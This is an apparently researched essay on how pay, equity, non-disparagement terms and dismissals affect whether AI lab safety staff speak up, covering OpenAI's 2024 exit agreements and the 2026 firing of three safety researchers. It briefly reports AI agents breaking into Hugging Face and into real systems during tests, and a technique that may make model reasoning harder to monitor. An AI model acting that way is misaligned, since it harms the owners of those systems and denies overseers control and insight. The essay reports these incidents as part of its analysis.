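The biggest difference between carriers and labs may be why people leave. The Navy plans for a sailor's departure, a replacement is often already on the way, and nobody on board concludes that the ship has become dangerous. Someone who resigns from a lab in protest leaves at short notice and may lose access to internal systems the same day, and those who stay see that a colleague they respected has given up. The carriers are good evidence that an organisation can stay safe while losing 30% of its people a year on a schedule, but much weaker evidence about a team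 that loses half its members in a dispute.

Some of the Navy's methods would be fairly easy to copy. A lab could train two people for every important safety test, have researchers spend some months in other teams, and not start a major release until a new team had practised its part. The last would be hardest because it would delay a product. Even the Navy, which doesn't compete for customers, was reluctant to admit that a ship wasn't ready.

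### When one lab's loss is another's gain

Sailors who leave one aircraft carrier often take what they know to the next. If people who leave an AI lab do the same, counting departures from a single company overstates the harm. Zeki's data, reported by Nolan, suggests that many stay in the field. Of the technical staff who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

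Several well-known safety staff have also moved between labs. John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and joined the start-up Thinking Machines in early 2025. Lilian Weng, another head of safety at OpenAI, also went to Thinking Machines. Keenable's *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* (2026), an automatically generated list that needs checking against other sources, reports that Weng returned to OpenAI in July 2026 and that Dylan Scandinaro moved there from Anthropic in February 2026 and became head of Preparedness.

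Others have gone to governments and independent evaluators. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, founded a research organisation, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Beth Barnes, also formerly of OpenAI, started the evaluation group that is now METR. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, took senior posts at the UK's AI Security Institute. These organisations would have found it much harder to test frontier models without people who had helped build or study them.

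The strongest example of norms spreading is Anthropic, which published its safety framework three months before OpenAI did. The people who left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 may have changed its written policy more as competitors than they could have as employees. But governments were also asking the labs for such policies in autumn 2023. Anthropic's success also added another company to the race that its founders say worries them.

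People who leave a lab can still ask the questions they learned to ask there, but confidentiality agreements stop them from sharing test results or internal disputes. A new employer may also ignore them or persuade them to change their views. To measure their influence, researchers would need to compare how teams behave before and after such a person joins, and no lab has published such a comparison.

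Even if norms transfer well between labs, moving careful people to careful companies can raise the total risk. Suppose two labs each have ten safety researchers, and each researcher has an independent 10% chance of catching a dangerous flaw in their own lab's model. Each lab then has a 65% chance of catching its flaw. If five researchers move from one lab to the other, the chance falls to 41% at the lab they leave and rises to 79% at the lab they join. The chance that both labs catch their flaws falls from 42% to 33%, because the eleventh researcher at one lab adds less than the tenth did at the other. This drop is serious if a single dangerous model from any lab could cause a catastrophe.

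The result changes if the first lab was ignoring its researchers. Someone whose warnings have no effect takes away little protection by leaving, and may add a lot at a lab that acts on them. Leike spent months asking for computing power, which suggests that his move to Anthropic could have been a gain on balance. Losing a researcher who regularly got tests added or launches delayed probably wouldn't be.

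Moving to an independent evaluator avoids part of the problem, because one person there can help check models from several labs. But evaluators, like auditors, still depend on what the company and its staff tell them.

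## Does high pay buy silence or independence?

Lab staff who tell an outside evaluator about a problem may risk a lot of money. An engineer who has to stay at the company to receive $6 million in shares has a strong reason not to annoy it, while a colleague who accepted the same offer a few years earlier may already have sold $6 million of shares and be able to afford to lose the job.

### How the labs pay their staff

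Lab staff get a salary and usually equity, which means company shares or rights to them. The two main kinds of rights are stock options and restricted stock units. A stock option lets an employee buy a share later at a price the company sets now, so it pays off only if the share price rises above that. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share, so it keeps some value even if the price falls.

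Employees come to own their equity gradually as it vests, typically over four years. Often none of it vests until they have stayed for a minimum period known as the cliff. Anthropic's cliff seems to be six months, since Jacob Coxon left after four months, two months short of it. OpenAI also had a six-month cliff until December 2025, when it told staff it was dropping the requirement, according to the Wall Street Journal.

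Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because there is no public market for them, but the company can arrange a tender offer, in which staff sell to investors or back to the company. In August 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at an $852 billion valuation. Outside investors had bought the shares in earlier rounds, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Those rounds came to $1.5 billion in 2024 and $6.6 billion in October 2025. According to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out a total of $14 billion by June 2026.

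The company decides when to hold a tender offer, who can take part and how much each person can sell. Staff also have a reason to avoid anything that might deter buyers. A planned offer was at risk in November 2023, when most OpenAI employees threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Sam Altman.

A public listing eventually removes most of the company's control over share sales, because shareholders can sell to anyone through the stock exchange. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, but Altman said in September that concerns about AI safety would keep it from going public in 2026. Critics suspect that OpenAI's finances were part of the reason (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*).

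### How much they get

The firmest figure for pay at OpenAI comes from the accounts of its British subsidiary. According to Ingham, the subsidiary employed 110 people on average in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each. Salaries averaged roughly £794,000 and share awards about £1.5 million. A few very highly paid researchers could account for much of this, since the office was small.

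The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, that was about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public.

The largest individual offers came from Meta in the summer of 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg was recruiting for a new AI lab. Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had offers of that size and that the money wasn't all a signing bonus. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years. These offers aren't typical of researchers' pay, but they indicate the most that someone leaving a lab might expect from a rival.

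Dario Amodei said at the time that Anthropic wouldn't match individual offers, because it assigns each recruit a level and doesn't negotiate. A fixed scale may also help dissenters a little, because managers have less room to punish a critic with a smaller award, though they can still withhold a promotion.

Anthropic's staff have become far richer than its accounts alone suggest. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, but an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion. The adjusted figure leaves out stock pay and non-cash donations to charity, which must have totaled about $2.3 billion. If the company averaged between 3,300 and 4,000 employees over those months, stock pay was at most about $700,000 per employee. But accountants generally value a stock award on the day the company grants it, and Anthropic's shares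 have since risen greatly.

*The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other awards. Anthropic sold shares at $83 in the IPO. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reports that staff holdings were worth about $232 billion at that price, or roughly $44 million per employee.

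The typical employee has much less than the average. Estimates that Cameron cites put up to 2,800 people above $10 million and 600 above $100 million. Among about 5,300 employees, that would make the median holding around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. These totals also appear to include unvested awards, which could be a large share because so many staff are new.

Employees can't yet sell most of their shares, even vested ones. The listing terms let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the first-day limit at 315 million shares for all current and former staff, consultants, officers and non-founder directors combined. At $83 each, those shares were worth about $26 billion. According to Canelakes's *'Voluntary,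 revocable'* (2026), most holders face restrictions on selling for up to 180 days, and the founders for up to 365.

### Why the same pay can have opposite effects

Suppose a lab promises two employees $8 million each in shares over four years. One has been there for a year. The other has finished vesting, sold $6 million of shares in a tender offer and kept $4 million after tax.

| | Newer employee | Longer-serving employee |
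|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares | $6 million | none |
| Vested shares, not yet sold | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cash from earlier sales | none | $4 million |

Both employees think the lab is about to release a model without enough testing. In this hypothetical, objecting in public brings a 25% chance of dismissal and lowers the share price by 5%, and their salaries are left out.

If the newer employee keeps the job, the lower price costs them 5% of $8 million, or $0.4 million. If the lab fires them, they lose the $6 million of unvested shares and 5% of the other $2 million, or $6.1 million in total. Their expected loss is about $1.8 million (0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 6.1). The longer-serving employee loses $0.1 million either way.

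If everyone's pay doubled, the newer employee's expected loss would double to about $3.7 million, giving them more reason to keep quiet. The other employee's expected loss would also double, but only to $0.2 million, and their savings would be $8 million instead of $4 million, so they would have more freedom to speak.

So high pay may discourage staff from speaking out in their first few years, then give them the financial freedom to do so later. If so, fast-growing labs will have more staff who keep quiet, because more of their staff are new. Most of Anthropic's employees are probably closer to the early stage, at least until they can sell more shares.

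A company can also move people back into the first column by giving them new awards. Many technology companies do this every year for established employees, and each award has its own vesting schedule. If the longer-serving employee gets another $6 million that vests over four years, being dismissed would again cost them a lot of money, although the cash they already have would make the loss easier to bear.

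Competition for staff has the opposite effect. If a rival would replace $5 million of the newer employee's unvested shares, dismissal would cost them only about $1.1 million, and their expected loss from objecting would fall to under $0.6 million. Competition protects employees most when they object inside the company, because a rival may not want to hire someone well known for publicly criticising their last employer.

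The longer-serving employee can also afford to retire, start a company or join a charity. If they do that instead of objecting, their independence does little for the lab's safety. High pay makes it easier for people who have sold their shares both to object and to leave, but their finances alone don't determine which they will choose.

### How OpenAI tied equity to silence

The example assumes that vested shares are safe. Until May 2024, OpenAI's staff couldn't rely on that.

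OpenAI gave people who left the company a long general release to sign, in which they gave up legal claims against it. The release included a non-disparagement agreement with no end date, which they also had to keep secret. OpenAI's equity at the time consisted of units that entitled the holder to a share of its profits, and the exit papers told them to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. In some cases that the journalist Kelsey Piper reviewed for Vox, OpenAI gave people only seven days to sign the document.

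OpenAI could also put pressure on former employees who kept their units. A tender offer was usually their only way to turn the units into cash, and the company's documents allowed it to exclude people from these offers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. This left him free to speak about the company, but he expected to lose his vested equity. The equity was worth about $1.7 million, according to The New York Times, and he said it made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

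Kokotajlo mentioned on an online forum what he had given up. On 17 May, a few days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned, Piper reported the terms of the agreement. Altman responded the next day, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that the provision should never have been in the documents, that he hadn't known about it, and that he was embarrassed.

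On 22 May, Piper published details of company papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. His signature makes it harder to believe that he didn't know about these powers, although chief executives do sign long legal documents without reading every clause.

The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. This meant Kokotajlo would keep his equity. OpenAI also released former employees from their non-disparagement terms, unless the promise had been mutual, and removed those terms from its standard exit papers. In June, after CNBC reported that former staff had been able to sell much less equity than current staff in tender offers, OpenAI promised to treat both groups equally.

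In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's staff agreements. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to rewards for reporting violations and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to the authorities. If so, the terms may have broken federal whistleblower rules. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

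Anthropic, like OpenAI, had used such terms. That same month Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that some of its past severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, and said the company wouldn't enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. Anthropic's later written promise not to use such terms to discourage safety concerns therefore changed its practice as well as stating a principle.

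The affair is very strong evidence that OpenAI made silence a condition of keeping equity, but much weaker evidence about how much that condition concealed. If the condition had suppressed many specific allegations, former staff might have published them after OpenAI lifted it, but few had done so by June. However, confidentiality agreements still applied, and some may have had friends at the company or more shares to sell.

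Money alone doesn't explain Kokotajlo's case either. He had most of his wealth at stake and objected anyway, while people with far more money signed. Some people will accept a large loss for a principle, but a lab can't count on having one of them on the right team.

### What research on fraud found

The best evidence on equity and silence comes from companies that misreported their accounts. If an employee exposes an accounting fraud, the share price usually falls, which lowers the value of the employee's own options. A company hiding fraud could therefore give staff more options to discourage them from reporting it.

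Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal tested this idea in a 2016 paper, *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*. They studied the stock options that several hundred US companies accused of financial misreporting gave to employees below the top executives. The companies granted more options while misreporting than they did in other years, and more than similar companies did. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegation.

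The pattern fits the idea that companies buy silence, but it has other possible explanations. A company with an inflated share price may find options a cheap way to pay people, whether or not it wants to keep them quiet. Options may also make employees more willing to help with a fraud, which would give them more to hide. The sample also misses any company that kept everyone quiet, because it can include only companies that somebody eventually accused of misreporting.

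Options can also lose proportionally more value than shares when the price falls. If a share falls from $83 to $41.50, the gain from exercising an option to buy at $80 drops from $3 to nothing. The gain from exercising an option to buy at $2.91 drops by only slightly more than half. Anthropic's older options therefore behave almost like ordinary shares, and the strongest form of the effect probably doesn't apply to their holders.

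In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than auditors or the SEC did.

When a company defrauds the US government, the law can give a whistleblower part of the money recovered. These rewards are most common in health care, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds in the sample, compared with 14% in other industries. Part of this gap may exist because staff can spot false medical bills more easily than false accounts, but it is also consistent with people responding to rewards for speaking up as well as to rewards for silence.

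A disputed safety judgment resembles accounting fraud in that employees may know something investors and regulators don't, and the company can lose money if they speak. But an accountant who finds invented sales can point to a false number and a broken law. A researcher who thinks a model needs another month of testing is making a forecast. Respected colleagues may disagree, perhaps nobody has broken a rule, and the researcher might be wrong.

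The effect on the share price is also less certain. Exposing a fraud shows investors that a company is worth less than they thought, but a warning that an AI model is dangerously capable may persuade some of them that the model is valuable. Coxon's accusations were very widely read, yet Anthropic listed two months later at about $1.5 trillion. If that is typical, critics at a lab risk losing little from a fall in the share price and much more from giving up unvested shares when they leave.

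A successful safety warning can also benefit the person who gives it in a way that exposing a fraud does not. The warning may prevent a disaster that would have destroyed the company and hurt the researcher too, whereas an accountant's stock options lose value however the fraud comes out. Someone who really expects a catastrophe therefore has a selfish reason to speak, but only if they think the company will listen.

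### When staff come to believe what pays

Employees can also keep quiet because they have sincerely persuaded themselves that there is nothing to report.

In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people identical papers from a lawsuit over a road accident. They asked each person to predict what a judge had awarded, and offered a bonus for a close guess. When people learned their side before reading the papers, those on the injured motorcyclist's side guessed about $18,500 more than those on the other side. When they learned it only after reading, the gap was about $7,000. Having an interest in the outcome seems to have changed how people read the evidence.

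An engineer who joins a lab and accepts $8 million in shares before studying its safety tests is in a similar position to the people who knew their side before seeing the evidence. The engineer may try to be fair and still find the reassuring results more convincing. Evaluators with no shares in the company would be less exposed to this bias, which is a reason to let them see the same results.

Evidence from finance suggests that whole professions can share a profitable mistake. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) looked at the homes bought and sold by 400 people who worked with mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 crisis. If they had secretly known that house prices were about to collapse, they would have sold their own homes or put off buying, but they timed the market no better than lawyers and stock analysts did. Most of them seem to have believed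 what they were telling their clients, though the study can't establish that their pay made them believe it.

The same test doesn't work well for AI. Employees who expect a model to cause a catastrophe can't protect themselves by selling shares, and a share price can rise while the danger grows. According to 金融界, Anthropic's tender offer in early 2026 was smaller than investors had wanted, possibly because some staff expected a better price after the listing. That is good evidence that staff were confident in the business, but hardly any evidence of how they viewed the risks.

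Some public statements suggest that wealth does not simply make people complacent. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed parts of Coxon's warning while working at Anthropic, and both seem to have stayed without needing to believe that AI was safe. Marks also says that the senior staff, who probably hold more equity than most, worry more.

Coxon attributed to colleagues the belief that no rival would be as careful. This is the most convenient belief for a worried employee, because it lets them keep their job and shares without dismissing their concerns. It may also be true, so it is difficult to tell whether staff believe it because of the evidence or because it suits them. One sign would be how readily they can name a discovery that would change their minds, and whether they act differently when it happens.

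### What a listing changes

Since 19 November, Anthropic's staff have been able to check the value of their shares throughout the trading day. The price closed at $97.17 on the first day and $87.64 two trading days later, according to Canelakes. Based on the roughly 2.9 billion awards in the filing, the average employee lost about $5 million on paper. Some staff probably think about the share price when deciding whether to delay a product.

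The pressure can start before a company goes public. *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (PYMNTS, December 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI wanted its staff to look for ways to raise short-term revenue rather than expand its user base. Even if the company cuts no safety work, an engineer who wants another month of testing now has to argue against a stated priority, and colleagues who hope to sell shares have a reason to side with the managers.

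Executives also have to consider how the company looks to investors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wants to sound as much like a normal business as possible. If he is right, an employee who describes the danger more bluntly is now contradicting what the company told its investors, and its lawyers may object even if its safety team agrees with the employee.

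Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors' duty to balance these interests gives them some legal protection if they delay a product and the share price falls, but employees' own shares would still lose value.

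Listing also benefits dissenters. Once the restrictions end, employees can sell their shares without waiting for the company to arrange an offer or worrying about being left out of one. Those who spread the money across other investments no longer depend on the lab's success.

A stock market listing also makes the company tell outsiders more. Nolan reports that Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. Investors can sue a company that conceals important risks, so managers have a selfish reason to take internal warnings seriously.

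In the same document, Anthropic warned investors that many employees had joined for its safety mission, and that morale could fall and people could leave if they felt the company wasn't living up to its values. Companies list almost every imaginable risk in these documents, so the warning is weak evidence that such departures are likely. But it does allow staff to tell executives that breaking a safety commitment is a financial risk, which may get more attention.

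Researchers could check whether equity has been keeping staff quiet by comparing how often they object before and after they can sell their shares. Many of Anthropic's employees will be able to sell a large part of their vested shares in early 2027, after the 2026 results. If longer-serving staff then object more often, while newer staff in similar jobs don't, that would suggest their equity had kept them quiet. A rise in resignations alone would be harder to interpret, because people who become rich often leave for reasons unrelated to safety.

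### Giving the money away

Some staff plan to give away much of what they earn, which should in principle make them less anxious to protect it. According to Canelakes, about half of Anthropic's employees take part in an equity donation programme and have pledged about $23 billion of stock, valued at $95 a share. That is 8–9% of what all staff held at that price. The company matches pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff.

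The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, but the filing describes their pledges as "voluntary, revocable", so they could still change their minds if the share price fell or their views shifted. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many staff who want to give sooner can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

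Pledging shares to charity reduces an employee's personal stake in the share price but can give them an altruistic reason to protect it. With a three-for-one match, an employee who pledges $1 million of shares expects the charity to receive $4 million. If the price falls by 10%, the charity receives $400,000 less. An employee who intends the money for AI safety research could conclude that protecting Anthropic's share price helps protect the world, and find it harder to object to a release than someone who planned to keep the money.

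Employees can weaken this link by choosing a charity or fund that sells donated shares quickly. After the sale, the value of the donation no longer depends on the company or the market, and objecting can't reduce it. The link remains if the charity keeps the shares. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife Cari Tuna fund AI safety work through Coefficient Giving, their philanthropic organisation. AsiaOne reports that they moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. The transfer removed their own financial interest, but the nonprofit still has more to give if Anthropic does well.

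The donations could also affect critics outside the company. An AI safety organisation that expects several million dollars from Anthropic's employees has a reason to be careful about criticising Anthropic, even if no donor asks it to. Such organisations can limit the problem by publishing who funds them and by separating the staff who evaluate labs from those who raise money.

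## Can one employee object without losing the job?

An employee who has sold all their shares can still lose their job, and with it any influence over what the lab does. Whether they object anyway depends partly on what they think happened to the last person who did.

### Why few complaints can be a bad sign

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, joined a study of medication errors in eight units at two hospitals. Investigators spent six months reviewing patients' charts and asking staff about mistakes, while Edmondson surveyed the staff about how their teams worked and how their nurse managers led them. The better-led units had more recorded errors, not fewer as she had expected. The highest unit's recorded rate was about ten times the lowest's.

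Edmondson suspected the better-led units were more willing to talk about mistakes, rather than more likely to make them. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results observed the units and interviewed staff. He ranked the units by how openly staff discussed errors, and his ranking closely matched the recorded error rates. In the less open units, nurses described managers who blamed them for mistakes.

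Edmondson's 1996 study had only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors each had really made, so it can't show that the open units were safer. But it is a good reason not to treat a low number of reports as a sign of safety. Suppose one lab has 100 safety problems in a year and its staff report 10, while another has 40 and its staff report 20. The first lab looks safer because it has fewer reports, although it has 90 unreported problems.

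In 1999 Edmondson published a larger study of 51 work teams at an office furniture manufacturer. The study popularized the term "psychological safety", which she defined as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". Her questionnaire asked, for example, whether the team held mistakes against people. Teams with high scores were more likely to ask for help, discuss errors and seek feedback. Teams that did these things performed better, according to managers and others who used their work. Confidence in the team's own ability didn't predict this behaviour once she accounted for psychological safety, so a confident team of researchers won't necessarily discuss its mistakes.

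These results are correlations from one company, and success may itself make teams more relaxed about errors. The risks Edmondson studied, such as looking ignorant in front of colleagues, were also smaller than dismissal. A safety researcher might speak freely to the ten people on their team but say nothing to the executive who decides on the release.

### How a whole company falls silent

In their 2000 paper *Organizational Silence*, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argue that silence across a whole organisation starts with managers who dislike criticism and believe that employees are mostly self-interested, that management knows best, and that disagreement is unhealthy. These managers keep decisions to themselves and create few ways for bad news to reach them. Employees then compare stories about what happened to colleagues who spoke up, and many come to believe that speaking up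 is dangerous or makes no difference.

The paper proposes a theory but doesn't test it. Three years later, Morrison, Milliken and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in various industries, and 85% said they had at some point felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would see them as negative or as troublemakers. Few labs could remove that fear just by promising not to fire anyone.

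Employees may stay quiet because they think objecting is dangerous or because they think it is useless. Protection from retaliation helps with the fear of danger, but not with the doubts of someone who has watched managers ignore earlier warnings. Jan Leike seems to have had the second problem at OpenAI, since his team asked for computing power for months and he kept his job until he chose to leave.

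Morrison and Milliken thought silence was more likely in organisations with many layers of management and in those with senior managers hired from outside. A fast-growing lab tends to acquire both. But they also thought shared beliefs about silence would be strongest where staff had worked together for a long time and knew each other well, so high turnover could weaken a habit of silence as well as good habits. Newcomers still hear stories from colleagues, though, and stories about sudden dismissals spread easily.

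### The three people OpenAI fired

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. OpenAI first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later the three published a four-page letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI.

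Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had all worked on AI safety for years, according to their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. She had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up. A staff petition had made the term popular that summer. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour.

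Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI had also asked METR, an independent evaluator, to examine the incident.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason each says OpenAI gave | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Studied whether people can catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning; technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
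| Balesni | Tested models for misalignment; worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT staff to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |

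Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI gave him no details of what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual".

OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had fired the three after "a thorough investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader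 wrote that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns" and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

### Which account fits better?

Some facts support the three employees. They worked on subjects that could embarrass or slow down the company, and two of them say they lost their jobs over contact with outsiders that their work required. If 2% of OpenAI's employees worked on safety, the chance of three randomly picked employees all being safety staff would be about one in 125,000.

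But safety staff who work with outside evaluators have far more chances to share something they shouldn't, so an investigation into sensitive information is more likely to catch them, and could easily catch several at once. On 1 September, The Information had published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. The three deny leaking the information and say the article damaged their work. A search for the source could still have uncovered other conduct that the company objected to, though OpenAI hasn't said it did.

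OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in controlling what information leaves the company. An employee who thinks a disclosure is harmless may not know which details would help a rival or a thief, and a company can't let every researcher make that decision alone. But OpenAI's account is hard to assess because it has given no example of what any of the three disclosed. It may be protecting their privacy or preparing for a lawsuit, but a company that was retaliating could have issued the same statements.

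Wang's case doesn't fit either account neatly. Opening an executive's email has little to do with METR, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, that OpenAI punished people for talking to evaluators. But if her account is complete, firing her for a mistake she reported within minutes would be unusually harsh.

Several missing facts would help to settle the question:

- What did each person share, with whom, and which written rule did it break?
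- Had other employees done the same without losing their jobs?
- Who decided on the dismissals, and had any of the three recently opposed that person?
- Did METR receive anything it should not have? METR declined to comment to NPR.

The most informative evidence would be how OpenAI treated product staff who committed similar breaches. Its explanation would look much stronger if it had dismissed them too, but retaliation would be the more likely explanation if it had only warned them.

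### Did the firings frighten the people who stayed?

Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They said conduct the company considered normal one month had become grounds for dismissal the next, which left "everyone at OpenAI" guessing what was allowed. Wang said people inside the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three.

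This could be true even if OpenAI had good reasons for every dismissal. An employee who knows that a colleague was fired for sending a particular confidential file can avoid sending such files and keep talking to METR, but one who knows only that the colleague worked with METR may avoid METR altogether. Keeping the reasons secret probably made the firings more frightening than they needed to be.

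The evidence that staff became afraid is thin because it comes from former employees with a grievance. Current employees' silence doesn't settle the question, since they would say little whether they were afraid or thought the company was right. A drop in how often OpenAI's safety staff contacted outside evaluators after October would be better evidence, allowing for the end of the Hugging Face investigation.

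To reassure them, OpenAI could do more than deny the charge. The letter asks it to keep Sam Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and to state how employees may work with outside organisations. OpenAI says it agrees with the recommendations. Written rules would be useful whichever account of the dismissals is correct, and employees could cite them later.

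### A similar dispute in 2024

OpenAI had previously fired a safety researcher over sharing information outside the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on Leike's superalignment team, lost his job in April 2024 after being accused of leaking. He gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June.

Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning. The company said it fired him over a different document, about the safety and security measures future AI would require, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed anything sensitive first and that staff often shared ideas in this way. When he asked what was confidential,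 he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

OpenAI replied that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure, and disputed much of his description of its work. But Aschenbrenner said the company had told him that the security memo was a major reason he was fired rather than warned. If that is right, OpenAI considered the outside sharing a real breach, and his internal objection made the penalty worse.

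It is often hard for an outsider to tell whether a critic was fired for the criticism or for breaking a rule. Most people who have worked anywhere for two years have broken some rule, so a manager who wants to remove a critic can usually find a real violation to cite. But someone who has broken an important rule can also point to an earlier criticism and claim retaliation. To judge, the outsider needs to know how the company treats employees who break the same rule but haven't criticized the company.

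In both disputes, which were more than two years apart, OpenAI thought the employees were breaching confidentiality, while the employees thought they were following normal practice. At a minimum, the company had not made the boundary clear to the safety staff most likely to reach it. A hostile reading is that managers benefit from an unclear boundary because they can decide afterwards who crossed it.

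### What Anthropic's best-known critic told New York

Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic a month before he testified to the New York City Council on 5 October, so he wasn't risking his job. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists two other former lab employees among the witnesses: Alex Turner from Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo from OpenAI.

Coxon said that AI companies "run on a startup mindset", moving fast and fixing things later, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). He thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path, and said this could end in extinction. The former employees described a reckless culture at their companies.

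Coxon had told Axios in September that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His testimony is therefore useful evidence of how someone who had trained models at two labs judged their general attitude, but it gave the council no specific incident at Anthropic to investigate.

Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI, Google and Meta also sent representatives. The representatives said their systems were improving people's lives and that they were focused on safety, and they were open to some of the council's proposals. Their assurances were general, perhaps unsurprisingly, since the accusation was also general.

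Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted part of Coxon's argument. Three days after the resignation made national news, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted him as saying that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Although he and Coxon agreed about the danger, they differed on whether a responsible person should keep building the technology in the meantime.

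Leaving also gave Coxon an audience that few current employees could reach. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits his posts with bringing three US senators from opposite sides of the AI debate to back the same bill. That seems to overstate the effect of one resignation, because the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed politicians. But even a partly successful resignation teaches worried colleagues that they may achieve more by quitting than by objecting, and the lab then loses them.

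### What staff say in private

The best-known attempt to gather the private views of lab staff is a 2024 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI for the US State Department. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024).

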